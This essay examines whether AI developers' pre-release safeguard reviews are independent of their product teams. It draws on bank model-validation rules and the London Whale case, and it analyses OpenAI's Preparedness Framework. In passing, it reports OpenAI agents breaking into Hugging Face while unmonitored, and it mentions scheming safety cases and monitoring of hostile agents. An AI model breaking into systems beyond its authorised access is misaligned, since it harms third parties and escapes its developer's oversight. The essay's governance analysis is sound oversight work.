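# Independence of safeguard adequacy reviews from product teams at AI developers

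## The conflict of interest in approving one's own safeguards

A safeguard adequacy review assesses, before an AI developer releases a model, whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough to go ahead. Such harms include a terrorist getting working help with a biological weapon, or a model breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting who may use it and securing the computers it runs on. At the leading developers, staff carry out the review under a policy the company wrote for itself, and its executives act on the result.

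A developer that approves its own safeguards also earns money from the release. Its verdict of "adequate" may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer with nothing to gain would have reached it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given how the practice has fared in other industries.

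### From finished model to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for testing and releasing models, shows the steps most clearly. Staff first run automated capability evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The threshold is "High" if the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it opens a route with no precedent.

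For a model over a threshold, the company compiles a safeguards report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

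OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model's cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on tests from the previous few days. The company paused work on Astra that fell short of its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before deployment. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It launched the model on 3 September, after what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a significant strengthening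 of protections against harmful cyber actions.

OpenAI warned that those protections might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a user's task, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Tightening a safeguard of this kind makes the product a little worse for some paying customers, so the launch team (the product, research and commercial staff responsible for releasing the model) has a reason to want the loosest version that passes review.

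OpenAI has since added earlier safety reviews, so the same judgement now comes up more than once in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers.

### What "enough" leaves open

An adequacy verdict is a judgment that the residual risk is acceptable given the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the conditions of release, not that the model is harmless. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it gives no number for "sufficiently", so a reviewer cannot look up whether a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of such harm is acceptable.

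Judgement also enters well before that final word. The list of routes to harm includes only those that somebody thought of. For each safeguard, the company chooses how to measure whether it works and what counts as a pass. If testers spend two weeks failing to get past a filter, the filter may be strong or the testers may be weak, and whoever writes the safeguards report has to judge which. Somebody must then combine all of this into one estimate of residual risk, which can't be checked against past frequencies because the event has never happened. SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, again with no fixed weight.

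The word "enough" is defensible here, because nobody can yet calculate such probabilities well and a precise limit might only move the guesswork into the estimate. But because it leaves room for honest disagreement, a desire to approve the safeguards can influence the decision without anyone breaking a rule.

### Three sources of bias

One source of conflict of interest is reviewing one's own work. The engineers who built a filter remember why each choice seemed reasonable, and they may overlook the same flaws they missed while building it. This problem does not depend on money and would also arise in a charity. Internal auditors have a rule against vouching for activities they are, or recently were, responsible for, as their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), explains in its position paper on dividing up risk work.

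*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's structured argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps when they held the argument to the rigour that a deployment decision demands. They attributed these gaps to the state of the field rather than to a failing particular to the company. The case is therefore evidence that a second reader is useful, but little evidence of whether DeepMind's staff slanted their conclusions.

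A reviewer who depends on the people who want the launch may see a problem and still approve the safeguards, because those people decide on promotions, control the team's budget, or will work with the reviewer again next month. A reviewer who has never touched the model is as exposed to this pressure as the engineer who built it.

The hardest bias to catch in a reviewer is sharing the company's hopes. People mostly join an AI developer because they believe in what it makes, and even a reviewer with no stake in the launch can read an ambiguous test result as good news. Writing about banks, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2015) listed the "natural optimism of risk takers" alongside skewed incentives and short-termism among the reasons for an independent control function. Working close to risk takers seems to spread their attitude. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from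 AI*, relays a criticism from banking that risk staff who sit too close to profit-seekers can adopt their appetite for risk. Reviewers with this bias can sincerely declare that they have no conflicting interests, so a declaration form will not reveal it. Psychologists have instead looked for it in experiments on auditors.

Self-review, dependence and shared hopes need different remedies. Assigning the review to someone who did not build the safeguards addresses self-review but not dependence. Changing who sets the reviewer's pay addresses dependence, but the reviewer may still share the product team's hopes. To address that, a company needs reviewers who do not share those hopes, or at least a standard of evidence that it set before the results came in.

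### The arithmetic of a release

Suppose a release is worth $200 million to the company and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, somewhat below the scale that OpenAI calls severe. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company would bear 5% of the damage, its own expected cost is $50 million. The release is therefore profitable for the company, even though it is a net loss for everyone taken together.

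The figures are invented, and the 5% is the one that matters. It could easily be low in practice, because most victims of such a disaster would be strangers to the company, some could never trace their loss to a particular model, and a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

The same gap distorts the choice of safeguards, which is closer to what a reviewer decides. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost the company $60 million in delay and lost sales, and would cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%.

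| | Release as planned | Release with stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.1% |
| Company's gain before any harm | $200 million | $140 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Company's 5% share of that harm | $50 million | $5 million |
| Net result for the company | +$150 million | +$135 million |
| Net result counting all the harm | −$800 million | +$40 million |

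The stronger safeguards would prevent $900 million of expected harm for $60 million, but a company that considers only its own finances would reject them because it would save just $45 million. The planned release benefits the company as long as the probability of disaster is below 4%, but when all the harm is counted, the release is worthwhile only below 0.2%. The reviewer's independence matters when the estimated probability falls between those two figures, which is a wide range for a risk that nobody can measure well.

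The table leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeded $800 million, releasing as planned would be worth it overall, though the stronger safeguards might still be the better choice.

Several forces push the company's share above 5%. At 20%, its expected cost in the first column would be $200 million and the profit would vanish. The most obvious force is liability. Schuett notes that private and public interests sometimes coincide, since preventing accidents also prevents lawsuits. A disaster would also hurt the company's reputation and the sales of its unrelated products. Researchers who care about safety can leave, and regulators can impose heavier rules. Schuett thinks that visibly good risk management might help a company with hiring, regulators and the courts, but he doubts that most employees or outsiders would notice the difference.

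OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that these forces can be strong. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and Astra's test results as adding urgency to its work on safeguards. By November OpenAI was describing pauses in internal training and said it was holding back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a finished model costs money, which counts against the idea that a developer will always take the profitable option. Still, this is the company's own account, and much of the restraint followed a public failure. A reviewer warning about a harm that has not yet happened cannot cite such a failure.

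### Independence, and the three lines

Organisational independence, one of at least three kinds relevant here, means that the people who want the launch do not appoint, direct or remove the reviewer. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' approach, the board hires and fires the head of audit and meets that person without management present. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety, according to a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may well be right, and early influence is valuable, but the merger also makes anyone in that department who later has to judge the result less independent of the people who built it.

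Financial independence means the reviewer's pay, shares, budget and future contracts do not depend on the verdict. For outside auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

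Independence in access to information means that the reviewer can reach test logs, failed experiments and staff without the launch team choosing what to hand over. Reviewers can lose this independence without noticing. Schuett cites research on the financial sector warning that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business side chooses to show them.

A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in others. An outside evaluator with two weeks' access to a model answers to nobody at the company, but depends on it for all its evidence and perhaps for its next contract. A member of the safety team may be able to read everything but also own shares that rise with a successful launch. Under the idea of effective challenge, bank supervisors also expect reviewers to have the power to get changes made.

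The usual way of dividing up these duties is the three lines model, which the IIA first published in 2013 and which spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Applied to an AI developer, it looks roughly like this:

- The first line makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. Examples are the research lead who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the product manager who plans its release.
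- The second line supports the first, monitors it and challenges it. An example is a risk team that reads the safeguards report, asks why nobody tested the filter in other languages, and recommends against release until somebody has.
- The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. An example is an auditor who goes back over the last five reviews to see whether the risk team received the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

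A safeguard adequacy review inside the company is second-line work, which limits its independence. Second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", according to the Institute of Internal Auditors, whatever the reporting lines. The risk team can be quite separate from the launch team and still answer to a chief executive who wants to launch. Internal audit is more independent, but it does not make the release decision; it tells the board whether the review can be trusted.

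The IIA replaced its position paper on the Three Lines Model in July 2026 but kept the basic structure (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reads the new text as asking second-line staff to keep sufficient organisational separation. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks complains that the new definition of the second line is so broad that it is no longer clear who belongs there; information security, for instance, both runs controls and advises on them. AI developers have the same difficulty whenever a safety team builds a misuse filter and then vouches for it, because the team may look like the second line on an organisation chart but is reviewing its own work on that filter.

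There is little evidence that the three lines of defence model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality studies of the question, even though three quarters of respondents in a large 2015 survey of internal auditors said their organisations followed the model. The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat stronger, though much of it comes from surveys. In one, covering 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but this does not show that risk fell. Critics also say that extra lines can create a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another has caught the problem.

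Internal audit is also the line of defense most often missing from AI developers' written safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, and seven got 0% for involving internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for filling this gap but concedes that auditors add friction and that senior management can capture them. The scores measure only what companies commit to in their policies, so a company with a zero may still have internal auditors. Large technology firms generally have them, but in 2022 Schuett judged that these teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society.

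## Setting the test: independent validation in banks

Banks have long had a smaller version of this problem. A trading desk may take only as much risk as its limit allows, and a computer model measures that risk. The lower the model's figure, the bigger the positions the desk can hold, so the people who use the model have a reason to prefer one that understates the risk. Bank supervisors therefore want someone other than its users to check the model, and they have described in some detail what makes a checker useful.

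### What a validator does

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. One common example is value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on only about one trading day in a hundred.

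For fifteen years the main US text on checking such models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7. It describes two main ways a model can do damage. The model may contain errors, anywhere from the theory to the data, or it may be sound but used for a purpose it was not built for, as when a bank applies an existing model to a new product.

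A validator looks for both. Before the bank starts using the model, the validator reads the developer's documentation, questions the assumptions, compares the method with alternatives and runs extra tests, such as changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. Once the model is in use, checks continue on the code, the data and how often staff override the output. The validator also compares the model's forecasts with what actually happened (back-testing). If validation turned up serious flaws, the agencies expected the bank to forbid the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until they were fixed.

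A safeguard adequacy review resembles the validation that banks do before they first use a model. The safeguards report's conclusion is mostly a judgement in words, so the report is not a model as banks use the term. The agencies excluded such qualitative methods from their guidance, but added in a footnote that banks should put them through a rigorous control process too.

### Why developers and users cannot do it alone

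The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted validators who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. They accepted that the developer, who knows the model better than anyone, may be the best person to run some of the tests, as long as an independent person critically reviews that work and does additional work. But they said the bank should not treat the developer as an objective source, or the only source, on the model's quality.

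Users have a reason to question a model, because they can suffer when it is wrong. The agencies agreed that questions from users can be healthy, but warned that they tend to be one-sided, because users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. A trader whose VaR comes out too high will probably complain the same day, but has no reason to complain if it comes out too low, because that leaves more room to trade.

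An AI launch team is in a similar position with a misuse filter. Customers complain when the filter blocks harmless requests, and the team passes the complaints on. Hardly anybody reports that the filter let a dangerous request through. A developer's staff can therefore criticize its safeguards often, but nearly always for being too strict.

### Effective challenge

The agencies wanted what they called "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them addressed. They held that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

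The Federal Reserve and OCC said that validators have better incentives when they are more separate from the development process, and that pay and company culture should support those incentives. They suggested tying validators' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they are. Separate reporting lines help, but the agencies did not regard independence as an end in itself. They wanted supervisors to judge it "by actions and outcomes", such as the problems that validators found and what management did about them.

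Competence means both technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A statistician who doesn't know how a trading desk works may check every equation and still miss that the traders use the model for a purpose it wasn't built for.

Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior management. Validators should be able to challenge developers and users and take their findings higher up, and control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. The agencies also said that outsiders can recognise influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

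Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. An outside professor with no stake in the answer and every relevant skill achieves little if the bank does not act on the report. The same is true of a chief risk officer who has the power to stop anything but no staff who can follow the mathematics.

### The London Whale

Nine months after the agencies published this advice, JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model that halved the measured risk of an office that later lost at least $6.2 billion. The press called the trader at the centre of the losses, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because his positions were so large. In 2013 the bank published a long account of the losses, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

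The positions belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In mid-January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit, and its positions were so large that they also pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the limits. The CIO could have cut its positions, but it was waiting for a new VaR model that it expected to produce a lower figure. Its staff believed the old model overstated the risk.

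An analyst in the CIO had built the replacement. According to the bank's task force, he had never built a VaR model before, had asked for more support than he got, and reported to the trader who had ordered the work. The validators belonged to a separate team, the Model Review Group. CIO staff pressed them to hurry, and the trader encouraged the analyst to keep pressing. The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result, and thought the group may have become more willing to overlook operational flaws. The group required only limited back-testing. At the end of January it approved the model, and the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

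The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand. The analyst had intended one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so each change came out half as large as it should have. The task force concluded that this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

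The new measure put the CIO back within its limit. The Senate investigators found that the nominal size of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter. In May the bank dropped the model, went back to the old one and restated the CIO's average VaR for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million. US and UK regulators later fined the bank about $1 billion in total.

Better validation might not have prevented the loss. The model was not used to choose the positions, and managers had plenty of other warnings: the Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. The bank's task force emphasized mistakes and weak controls, while the Senate investigators described a bank that raised or recalculated its limits when it should have reduced its risk.

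On validation, though, the case is instructive because the formal structure was fairly sound. The validators did not work for the traders and had the authority to refuse approval. They still approved a flawed model on a timetable driven by the people who needed it, and missed an error that an independent recalculation would probably have exposed. The task force also found that the CIO's own risk managers saw themselves more as consumers of the model than as sharing responsibility for it.

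### What the regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2 (covering letter, Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies kept effective challenge in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

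The agencies loosened their guidance on independence. They dropped the sentence about validators having no stake in the result and the suggestions about validators' pay. They now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. In *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the consultancy Management Solutions likewise reads the guidance as emphasising the quality of the review more than strict organisational independence.

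This is a smaller change than it looks, because the agencies already wanted to judge independence by outcomes in 2011. JPMorgan's experience supports the new wording, since its validators were respectably placed in the structure but did a poor review. But a supervisor needs much longer to judge the rigour of a review than to check a reporting line, because judging rigour means redoing part of the review.

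Two smaller changes look odd beside the JPMorgan case. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators now accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The old guidance already let control staff grant temporary exceptions, but subject to checks such as a timeline for finishing the validation. The CIO could well have claimed an urgent business need in January 2012. The agencies also removed simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", from the definition of a model. In 2011 they had described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it rested on statistical theory, but its best-known error was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

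The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more qualified, stating that departing from the guidance "alone" will not bring criticism. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

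The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, saying that both are new and changing fast. A contributor to American Banker objected in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers would have to sort out the resulting problems themselves. The agencies had promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", to gather views before deciding whether to act. A June 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described that request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November.

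Two other documents are easy to confuse with it. The FDIC has asked for views on how it examines banks' computer systems, including some questions about AI threats, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for looking at banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that the framework adds no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Both documents concern banks that use AI, and neither covers how an AI developer should judge its own safeguards.

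### The stricter British version

British regulators ask for more visible separation. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. *Model risk management principles for banks*, in effect since May 2024, says that validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Those banks should show that validators have separate reporting lines from the model's developers and owners.

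Someone other than the validators approves the model and is responsible for making sure the bank carries out the validators' recommendations for fixing it. Validators should have access to the board or its committees. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole arrangement. The bank assesses itself against the principles at least once a year and sends the findings to its board.

The Prudential Regulation Authority applies these principles to models "regardless of technology", including machine learning, and has no exclusion like the American one for generative AI. It made modest changes in April 2026. One amendment clarified that banks do not have to meet these expectations to get their internal models approved (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). Another, in *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026), told the same banks to also assess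 the models they use for stress tests against SS1/23.

### Where the analogy fails

JPMorgan's loss fell mainly on JPMorgan. The bank's leaders had good reason to want an accurate VaR figure, even if one office did not, and a validator who refused the model would have been protecting the bank from one of its own desks. The Federal Reserve and OCC argued for validation on the ground that the bank as a whole ultimately bears model risk. An AI reviewer may instead have to protect people outside the company from the company itself, and a correct objection could still cost the company money, as in the invented release described earlier.

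The contrast is one of degree. A big bank's failure also hurts depositors and taxpayers, which is much of why bank supervisors exist, and an AI developer can also lose a lot from a disaster. But bank validators get part of their influence from senior management's support, which AI reviewers can count on less.

Back-testing is the other large difference. Losses should exceed the figure from a 99% one-day loss model about 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Suppose an error halves that figure, as the new model did at JPMorgan. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, losses will then exceed the halved figure on about 31 days a year, and a validator who counts them will notice within a couple of months. The table compares this with a developer that makes ten releases a year (an invented number) and whose reviewers put the chance of disaster at 0.1% per release when it is really 1%.

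| | Daily loss model | Safeguards on AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Losses exceed the figure on 1% of days | 0.1% chance of disaster per release |
| Truth, if the claim is wrong | The figure is half what it should be | 1% chance of disaster per release |
| Trials in a year | 250 trading days | 10 releases |
| Expected events if the claim is right | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Expected events if the claim is wrong | About 31 | 0.1 |
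| Chance of a year with no events if the claim is wrong | Practically zero | 90% |

The AI developer's reviewers are wrong by a factor of ten, and the company has an even chance of going almost seven years without finding out. It would need a clean record over about 3,000 releases to show from that record alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk per release is below 0.1%. Even that figure holds only if each release carries the same risk, which is false when every model is more capable than the last.

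Developers can back-test some predictions about events that happen often. They can predict how many test attacks will get past a filter, or how quickly staff will spot a banned user who comes back, and then compare the predictions with the results. The Federal Reserve and OCC similarly recommended that banks using models with long forecast horizons watch early-warning measures while the full record builds up. These tests are useful, but they cover only part of a safeguards report. Nobody can back-test the step from "one attack in 500 gets through" to "the chance of mass casualties is acceptably low". Attackers also change their methods, so a filter's measured failure rate may not hold for long.

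The agencies' advice for models that a bank cannot validate properly because data are scarce carries over well to AI developers. The bank should write down what it could not test, tell senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. The agencies also warned against taking comfort from cautious-looking assumptions, since picking an extreme point on a distribution is not cautious if the distribution is wrong. When a safeguards report "assumes the worst case," a reviewer should ask how the company knows what the worst case is.

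Reviewers' incentives matter more at AI developers than at banks because there is no record of outcomes to check their reviews against. If a bank validator passes a bad VaR model, losses will probably expose the mistake within the year. An AI reviewer who passes weak safeguards will most likely never be proved wrong, and one who blocks a release will never be proved right. Outsiders therefore have less evidence for judging how rigorous a review was. For this reason, the approach US regulators took in 2026, judging a review more by its rigour than by where the reviewers sit in the organisation, suits banks better than AI developers. The British insistence on visible separation seems the safer model to copy, although the JPMorgan case shows that separation is not enough by itself.

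Banks also answer to outside supervisors. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut them down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Such questions strengthen the position of anyone inside the bank who has already been asking them. For example, a validator under pressure can point out that an examiner may want to see the file.

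Bank supervisors also miss problems. The Senate investigators criticised the OCC for failing to question JPMorgan's new VaR model even though it sharply cut the portfolio's measured risk. More recently, Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to withdraw policy changes that curb examiners' enforcement powers, as FedScoop reported. But AI developers' reviewers have no outside oversight as established as bank examination to support them. Government testing of the kind OpenAI planned for GPT-6 Astra is a useful check on the model, but the testing agency may not learn which results the company's own reviewers saw or who was pressing them to finish.

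### Three questions for an AI developer

With these differences in mind, we can turn the bank conditions into questions about any developer's safeguard adequacy review. A poor answer to any one of them makes a verdict of "adequate" hard to rely on.

1. *Incentives: what would it cost the reviewers to find the safeguards inadequate?* The answer should cover who sets their pay, promotion and budget, whether they hold shares that a successful launch would lift, and whether any of them helped to build what they are reviewing. It should also cover pressure over timing, because the people who hurried JPMorgan's validators did not need to be their bosses. Since outcomes will rarely correct a biased AI reviewer, a developer should meet a stricter standard here than a bank.

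2. *Competence: could the reviewers have found a serious flaw that the builders had missed?* They need to understand both the safeguards and the people who might try to defeat them. They also need the raw evidence and enough time to run tests of their own. Bank rules make the model's owner responsible for handing over what validators need, which is a weak protection if the launch team is the owner. One practical check is to ask for an example of a problem that the reviewers found and that was not already in the safeguards report.

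3. *Influence: what happened the last time the reviewers objected?* The best evidence is a release that the company delayed, narrowed or changed because of them. A new review team may have no such history, in which case the next best evidence is written authority: whether the reviewers can stop a release or only advise, who can overrule them, whether that person must give reasons in writing, and whether the reviewers can take the matter to the board without permission from the executive who overruled them.

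## Tracing the decision at OpenAI

OpenAI reviews its safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because the text, most of it from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it builds, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it still used the framework's High and Critical levels in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for a model launched in November, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So version 2, from April 2025, is the one to read.

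OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its official framework under California's law on frontier AI and as its public summary for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires. Some of the rules below may therefore be promises that OpenAI could drop without breaking any law.

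Version 2 did not specify safeguards for the Critical level. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical without having published a new version. The post announcing this has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI did have some kind of standard. But it published the post two days before the launch, and outsiders cannot tell whether it settled the standard before or after seeing the test results. The order matters because a standard settled after reviewers know the results does little to protect them from wishful thinking.

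### What reaches the Safety Advisory Group

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that are substantially more capable than existing ones, even if only employees use them, and big changes to an existing product, such as letting customers retrain a model. The SAG decides doubtful cases, which makes it harder for others to avoid a review by deciding that a product doesn't need one.

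A safeguard review also depends on an earlier judgement about how capable the model is. When one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's monitoring was not running on it. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to OpenAI having underestimated what the model could do. An independent review of safeguards would not have helped if everyone had accepted that estimate. On paper, the SAG is well placed to question such an estimate because it judges capabilities as well as safeguards.

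For malicious users, staff have to show at least one of three things: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Evidence might include how much effort expert testers needed to get past the model's refusals, how long staff took to block a known trick, or how many accounts testers could open without detection. Staff make separate arguments about a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. For example, they might have testers act as a hostile agent and count how often monitoring detects them.

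All this goes into the safeguards report, together with any notable limitations of the evidence. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing. That saves effort, but a reviewer will often be looking at evidence gathered on an older, weaker model.

OpenAI does not say who writes the report. In the framework it writes only "we compile", so the rules would allow the engineers who built a filter to set its pass mark and then report on its performance.

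The SAG has three possible findings: it can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose better safeguards or a narrower release. None of these is "do not release", although the SAG could presumably get the same result by setting conditions that nobody can yet meet. OpenAI also wants the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". This can be read as sensible, since people soon stop listening to reviewers who demand every safeguard they can think of, and the wording still puts mitigation first. But the executives who receive the recommendation already have good reason to think about disruption. If the reviewers reduce their request beforehand, the chief executive doesn't see the full extent of the disagreement. In the hypothetical release described earlier, a SAG that followed this instruction closely might never ask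 for the $60 million safeguards.

### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone they designate, appoints the members of the SAG for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, a role that is supposed to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI does not describe a vote. The group could apparently still recommend release if the chair favored it and every other member thought the safeguards inadequate.

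Very little is public about the SAG's members. The framework calls them "an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", and in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) likewise described a cross-functional body. Version 2 does not name the members, give their number, limit what other jobs they may hold, or require them to step aside when the group reviews their own work. "Cross-functional" suggests that they do have other jobs, possibly in research or product. A bank examiner would first ask whether the validator built or uses the model, and an outsider cannot answer the equivalent question about the SAG.

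The Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) position in the organization is clearer. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it an independent committee of the board and named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI described it as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Its members are less involved in launches than the SAG, but they also have less direct access to the test logs and depend on management for most of what they know.

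### From recommendation to launch

In making the final decision, leadership formally accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG, so the rule as written would let it approve a release on which the SAG had given no opinion. OpenAI's explanation is that the SAG has no power to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by prolonging the discussion. The rule is broader than that purpose requires, because a deadline would have been enough to stop a filibuster. OpenAI's promise not to release a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk would still apply, but only leadership would judge whether OpenAI had kept it.

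The SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board does not need the chief executive's agreement to use these powers, but it may not know when to use them. The framework does not require anyone to tell the SSC that leadership has rejected the SAG's advice, and it gives the SAG no way to take a disagreement to the committee itself. Timing also matters because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo what users did with it in the meantime.

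OpenAI's staff can learn more about these decisions than outsiders can. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive material. Employees can also report suspected breaches. An override would therefore be hard to hide inside the company. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but that promise does not cover the SAG's recommendation, so leadership could publish a good argument for a release without mentioning that its own reviewers had rejected it.

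Leadership also controls the rules. The SAG comments on proposed changes to the framework, which then go through the same process as any other decision. The August rewrite will presumably take this route, which would let the executives bound by the framework decide how strict it is.

### What changed after 2023

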